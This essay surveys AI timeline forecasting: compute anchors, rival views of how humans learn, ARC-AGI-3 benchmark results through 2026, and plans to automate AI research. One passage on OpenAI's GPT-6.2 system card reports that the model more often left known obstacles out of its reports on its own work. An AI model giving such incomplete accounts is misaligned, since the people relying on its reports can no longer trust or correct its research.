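Some people use 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound on training compute. They reason that evolution produced human intelligence with that much computation, so a machine that did the same amount of searching should succeed too. In 2012 Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out that this ignores a selection effect. Anyone who wonders how likely intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

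Suppose only one in a million planets with as much animal life as Earth ever produces a species that can do science. The scientists on that planet would look back and count 10^41 FLOP. But repeating the process would take about a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss evidence that reduces this worry. Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately from our ancestors, and people could have existed without either. If several branches of the animal kingdom developed flexible learning, that much intelligence does not seem to require extraordinary luck. But only one species has invented mathematics, so we have no independent case for the last step. Philosophers also dispute how far to trust inferences from our own existence. In any case, the selection effect is a problem only for someone who plans to repeat evolution's search. Engineers who study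 a brain or train a model on human writing start from the result of that search, so it doesn't matter to them how lucky evolution was.

Another objection is that Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems. A simulation would also have to calculate how food grows, water flows and predators move. Cotra expected this to take much less computation than running the animals' brains, but the amount depends heavily on how detailed the simulation is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we used 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second for the environment, less than half of what the brains need. Spread over the Earth's surface, this allows nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, enough for a fairly good video game. But it gives each of the 10^21 worms only 4,000 FLOP per second for everything around it. If each worm needed its own detailed world, at 10^11 FLOP per second, the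 total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

The worms may not need such a world, or intelligence might be able to evolve in much simpler surroundings. Nobody knows the simplest environment that would work. So 10^41 is not a proven upper bound, although a search that used modern training methods could also need far less computation. Cotra did not lower her estimate to account for such improvements, partly to allow for computation she might have missed.

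### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach. According to Alexander's summary, he did not trust the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant before anyone reached the estimated amounts of compute. How much computation a task requires depends on what engineers know. In 1900 nobody could have built an aeroplane by spending more on the existing designs, but twenty years later many people could.

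Alexander's earlier article *Bio Anchors* includes a concrete version of the objection. If new ideas only gradually reduce the compute needed for training, at about the rate Cotra assumed, then someone with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks. Without the right idea, a task can be impossible with any amount of compute anyone could obtain, and a smooth rate of improvement doesn't account for this.

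This is a strong objection to predicting a date from biology alone. Alexander replies that no such change of method had interrupted the trend by 2026, and that Cotra's model would have given a reasonable forecast with better estimates of algorithmic progress. But six years of fairly smooth progress in neural networks can't show how much computation a different method would need. If people learn by a general procedure that nobody has yet discovered, as Sutskever suspects, the most important quantity is the time it will take to discover that procedure, which none of the anchors measures.

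### If one lifetime is enough

Training runs have already passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch, Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, and the largest run of 2025 used 500 times the raw figure. These models learned a great deal, but they needed far more data than people do, and none has transformed the economy in the way Cotra had in mind. If computation were all that mattered, they should have learned at least as well as people.

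So a childhood's worth of computation is not enough with the methods companies have used. This is evidence against the idea that any reasonable learning procedure will become as capable as a person once it has as much computation as a brain. It doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is too little for a better procedure, or for the same procedure with the right priors. The brain may also do much more than 10^15 FLOP per second, as Sutskever's remark about neurons would suggest, in which case nobody may have passed the true figure yet.

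In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that the brain uses a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep networks but simple enough for people to understand. He says he doesn't exactly believe this. On these assumptions, Cotra's point that someone would already have trained such a model doesn't apply, because nobody has discovered the algorithm yet. Byrnes thinks it plausible (more than 25% likely) that a full training run would cost under $10 million once engineers had the algorithm working well.

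Byrnes also argues that Cotra counted the inefficiency of human technology twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer. By Byrnes's estimate, a computer performing 10^15 FLOP per second might use 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human inventions are usually worse than natural ones would raise the computer's power use to 200 megawatts, which Byrnes considers unjustified.

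He thinks the real factor should be well below 1. Carlsmith's figure estimates the compute needed to imitate the brain's signals, but a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, whereas it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop might only be calculating a sine, which takes one line of code.

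Byrnes is right about the double counting, but that removes only one of Cotra's reasons for the factor of 1,000. Her strongest reason was that artificial networks need much more experience than people, and a conversion from neurons to FLOP does not account for this. Byrnes avoids the problem by assuming an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain. His low estimate therefore depends mainly on whether his view of human learning is correct.

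He has since guessed that a single consumer graphics card could run a human-level AI. If such a card performs 10^14 FLOP per second, a billion seconds of experience would take 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the raw lifetime figure. Learning at human speed on one card would take 32 years, so developers would still want to train on many cards, if they could find a way to divide the work.

Cannell reached a less extreme estimate in 2022. He proposed that the abilities of a well-designed brain or network depend mainly on its net training compute, the operations it performs per second multiplied by how long it learns. He estimated this at 2 × 10^22 operations for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human, the last being ten times the raw figure that Cotra used. Humans are unusual, in his account, because their large brains learn for a long time and because language gives them access to what earlier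 generations discovered. He predicted that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032.

Cannell's model fits the view that human learning is general-purpose, since it doesn't require special human circuits. But the evidence for the model is weak. He chose and ranked fewer than twenty systems himself, and it isn't obvious how to compare a raven with a program that plays *Minecraft*. The largest training run of 2025 used 50 times the compute in his estimate for a human, but it didn't produce a system that learns from as little data as a person does. Cannell allowed for this by saying that compute sets a limit on ability and that better algorithms might still be needed. This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because he can attribute any shortfall to the algorithm.

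Others think that learning from as little data as people do will take more computation than today's systems use. Knoche expects engineers to close much of the data gap with larger models, replay and simulation, all of which use extra computation. Suppose that a network had 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, and received 200 billion tokens, the top of Patel's allowance for language and the senses together. A single pass through this data would take

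6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 10^26 FLOP,

which is within reach of current companies. But the best results on small data sets come from going through the data many times, as the developers of *q0* did. A thousand passes would take about 10^29 FLOP, or 240 times the largest run of 2025.

This is a million times more than the estimate for Byrnes's graphics card, although both describe a machine that learns from roughly one lifetime's experience. Byrnes assumes that engineers will find a procedure that needs much less computation per example. The larger figure is based on the assumption that they will keep something like the present procedure and compensate with size and repetition. Both figures are far below 10^41 because neither includes the compute needed to repeat evolution's search.

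## How the answer changes expectations about algorithms and the pace of progress

None of these compute estimates includes the time it will take to find a better learning procedure. People who agree that current AI lacks one still make opposite forecasts.

### One belief, two forecasts

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that people often discussed ten or twenty years ago, and that Yudkowsky in particular defended. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computation. Byrnes thinks language models lack the brain's way of learning, and he expects a sudden jump once somebody discovers it. Some sceptics agree with him about what is missing but conclude that general AI is a long way off. They think companies make up for their models' slow learning with huge amounts of data, an approach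 that won't work for jobs that leave few records or keep changing.

Byrnes's forecast also requires that a version of the method that barely works soon leads to one that works very well. This is plausible if the method is as simple and needs as little computing power as he thinks, but even simple ideas can take years to refine. Suppose the first version needs 1,000 times as much data as a person, and researchers improve it tenfold each year. It would take three years to match people, which is long enough for other companies to notice the method and copy it. The transformer was introduced in 2017, but ChatGPT, which made it famous, didn't appear until late 2022. Byrnes could reply that developers spent much of that time gathering data and computing power, and that a brain-like method would need much less of both.

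The sceptics must assume both that nobody will find the method soon and that nobody can build general AI without it. It is hard to be confident of the first assumption. If the chance of discovery is 3% each year, the chance within ten years is about 26%, and at 10% a year it is about 65%. To put the chance within seven years below 1 in 1,000, a sceptic would have to put the chance in any one year at about 1 in 7,000. Research on human learning doesn't support an estimate that low, but it doesn't show which higher estimate is right.

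Someone could also accept both forecasts and expect a long wait followed by a jump. Evidence about human learning is more relevant to the jump than to the wait. Engineers who found one compact learning procedure could improve machines at nearly everything, whereas if human learning depends on many specialised learners, they might have to copy or replace them one by one.

### Building breadth one task at a time

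AI companies might not need a human-like learner if they can train a model on enough separate tasks. They start with examples from paid experts, and the model then practises through reinforcement learning. A program or marking scheme picks out the model's good attempts at a task, and training makes similar attempts more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes this use of reinforcement learning as a way of turning computation into training data.

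Learning from practice only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is only 0.1%, and the model will probably have nothing to learn from. The model needs the experts' examples to raise its success rate enough for practice to be useful.

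The method is very inefficient, but Patel argues that this hardly matters for common tasks because a company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a model one skill costs $50 million and customers use the skill a billion times, the training costs 5 cents per use. If a person's training costs $100,000 and she does 20,000 similar jobs in her career, it costs $5 per job. The model's training costs 500 times as much as hers in total, but is 100 times cheaper per use. If customers use the skill only 1,000 times, however, the model's training costs $50,000 per use.

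Patel therefore expects the approach to fail in jobs where people deal every day with problems unlike those in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI makes them more productive. He also mentions robotics, where people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations.

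If Patel is right that data drives most progress, we should expect gradual improvement across many companies. He cites Epoch's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can train on the answers a model gives to the public, but can't copy a secret training technique that way. This is reasonable, though techniques can also spread when competitors hire each other's staff and read the same research. A secret learning method of the kind Byrnes expects could produce a much longer lead.

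### Advice to aim for fast adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues think AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and also do useful things that people can't. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns a new task and the range of tasks it can learn. They also recommend training systems to predict unlabelled data and building models of the world that a system can use for planning.

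One argument for specialisation is that resources are limited, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them than one that divides the same effort among thousands. This assumes that the tasks have little in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn, but 8 of those go on material that all the tasks share. Separate systems would need 1,000 units in total, while a single system that learns the shared material once would need only 208. Language models benefit from this kind of sharing, which is why companies start with one pre-trained model and then train it for particular jobs.

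The advice partly fits both approaches. A fast adapter needs a broad way of learning but can specialise afterwards. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions of general AI because nobody can measure them, but their own has a similar weakness, since people will disagree about which tasks are "important". If they are right about specialisation, though, forecasters should give a separate date for each field.

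### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's measure, how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills, also emphasises learning. For one task, the central part of his formula is roughly

credit = difficulty / (priors + experience).

Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system encountered during training. Priors and experience count only as far as they contain information about the solution. Suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first starts with 0.1 of the solution and needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second also starts with 0.1 but needs 4.9 of experience because it has to see the same information many times, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1. The third needs only 0.1 of experience, but its developers supplied 0.9 of the solution, so it scores 0.5/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5.

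Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the full definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. The result also depends on how we count pre-training. If we count it as experience, language models get very little credit for most of what they can do, but if we treat a finished model as the learner, pre-training becomes part of its priors.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that Chollet calls human intelligence general while admitting that it is general only "in a limited sense". Their objection is mostly to the word, because Chollet always measures intelligence over a particular range of tasks. A forecaster can use his measure without deciding whether to call that range general.

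### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of learning. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. Language models did badly on these puzzles until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Between them, people solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, though different groups tried different games.

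The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person. At the launch, the human standard for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. The score for a level was

(human actions / AI actions)^2,

with a maximum of 1. A system that took twice as many actions as the person scored 25%, and one that took five times as many scored 4%. The organisers planned to stop a system at about five times the human number. The best score at the launch was 0.37%, so the models must have failed nearly every level.

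Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general AI. Scores then rose rapidly, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

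ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can write notes to itself but otherwise loses its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol.

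The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter figure is fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". At the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to continue to need fewer actions.

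By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't give a harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so comparing these scores with 62.7% would be wrong.

These results are strong evidence against the view that current methods cannot produce quick learning in unfamiliar situations. Astra worked out each game's rules from the game itself and wrote them in a compact notation of its own. EMPA did something similar, but its designers supplied the language for describing rules and a list of the objects on the screen. Astra evidently acquired comparable abilities through training.

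Still, the test counts a model's actions but not the computation it does between them or the vast amount of data it saw before its first game. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games. DeepSeek's October model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee success on another. The games are also short, so they test the first hour of learning, when a model can keep everything it has discovered in its context, and not the months of practice that make someone an expert.

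ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Real work often has neither. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often had trouble working out what its user wanted. He reports that most user feedback was negative.

### Do the puzzles favour human eyesight?

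*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) states a common objection in its title. People see the grids as pictures, with shapes and symmetries, while language models usually receive them as rows of symbols. The models' early failures may therefore have been due more to difficulty perceiving the grids than to difficulty learning.

Results on the first version of the test are good evidence for this. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, whose design preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. A suitable prior evidently replaced a great deal of pre-training. But the same approach solved only about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, so visual perception is unlikely to be the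 whole difficulty.

The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This result doesn't fully support The Decoder's conclusion that perception was not the obstacle, because the harness may have handled some of the perception in the first game. Astra's later success is stronger evidence, since it represented the games in symbols and didn't need anything like human vision.

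The objection matters more for what the test shows about people. ARC Prize limits the games to what it calls core knowledge priors, such as ideas about objects, and people already have these, whether they inherited them or learned them as infants. In Dubey's study, players took about 11 times as long to finish a game when the researchers hid its visual clues. People's success at ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that they learn efficiently in general. A better comparison would include games whose patterns are equally unfamiliar to people and machines.

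### Automating AI research first

Patel says that for jobs task-by-task training can't handle, the companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Under this plan, a system that learns inefficiently would discover a better way to learn.

The idea is consistent, because finding a learning method and using one are different tasks. An automated researcher could propose thousands of changes to a training program and measure how much data each version needed. Companies can check the results automatically, which makes this work suitable for reinforcement learning. But results from a small model may be misleading about a large one, and someone still has to think of an idea worth testing. Patel leaves open whether the plan will work.

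The newest evidence in its favour comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical". It was the first model at this level that OpenAI had released outside the company. The tests included finding out why real experiments had failed, writing faster programs for OpenAI's chips, and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the last task a "huge jump".

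All of these tasks have a clear measure of success, and none requires a fundamentally new learning method. Mowshowitz also thinks the tests are insufficient alone but adequate when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. The model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could damage later research.

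Researchers also have to judge which experiments and conclusions are worthwhile. This judgment is probably harder to automate than engineering, because a computer can't check whether a question was worth asking as easily as it can time a program.

If so, automation will speed up research less than the engineering results suggest. Suppose engineering takes up half of a project's time and AI makes the engineering ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before. To go much faster, the researchers would also have to automate the choice of questions and reduce the time they spend waiting for experiments.

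Even modest help from automated researchers makes the sceptics' forecast harder to defend, because it raises the chance of finding a better learning method in any given year. It could also make the discovery more sudden, because a company that found the method this way would already have large data centres and could try it at full scale immediately.

### What to watch for until late 2028

The three views of human learning imply different forecasts for AI over the next two years. The table lists observations that should change our confidence in each forecast.

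| View of human learning | Forecast for AI | Would make the forecast more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general-purpose procedure | A jump in many fields at once, on an unknown date | One new training method cuts the data needed for language, video and robotics at least a hundredfold | Data needs fall only through many separate improvements that each help in one field |
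| Many specialised learners | Uneven progress, fastest where people have left good records | Models remain poor at trades with few records, and each field needs its own built-in assumptions | One model learns several such trades from the training that a human apprentice gets |
| A general learner guided by inborn signals and culture | Steady progress as engineers find useful rewards and a good order for lessons | Networks with several rewards, switched on in stages, learn far more from a child's recordings | Networks that only predict what comes next learn just as much from the same recordings |

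The best indicators of when general AI will arrive depend on how people learn. If people have a general learning procedure, a model that matched a 12-year-old's language after training on a few hundred million words would be a reason to expect general AI much sooner. If human learning is specialised, the effort needed to teach a model each new skill is more informative, and a rapid fall in that effort would be a reason to expect general AI sooner. On the third view, engineers should check whether each added reward helps by itself. If rewards help only in exact combinations, finding those combinations could take a very long time.

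Another jump in a benchmark score would be weak evidence that someone has found the missing method. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months, and several companies made that gain within weeks of each other, which is hard to explain by one secret discovery. Byrnes's forecast would look much more plausible if a single company stayed years ahead while using far less data than its competitors.

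Patel's bet about software engineers is easy to check but won't settle much about learning, because cheaper software could lead companies to order so much more of it that they need extra engineers even if AI does most of each project. A more useful test would give AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers every few months and ask the researchers who wrote them to judge the results. If the researchers accepted most of the results, people should expect automated research to find better learning methods sooner. If they still rejected most of them in late 2028, despite much better AI scores on engineering tests, the sceptics' case would be stronger.
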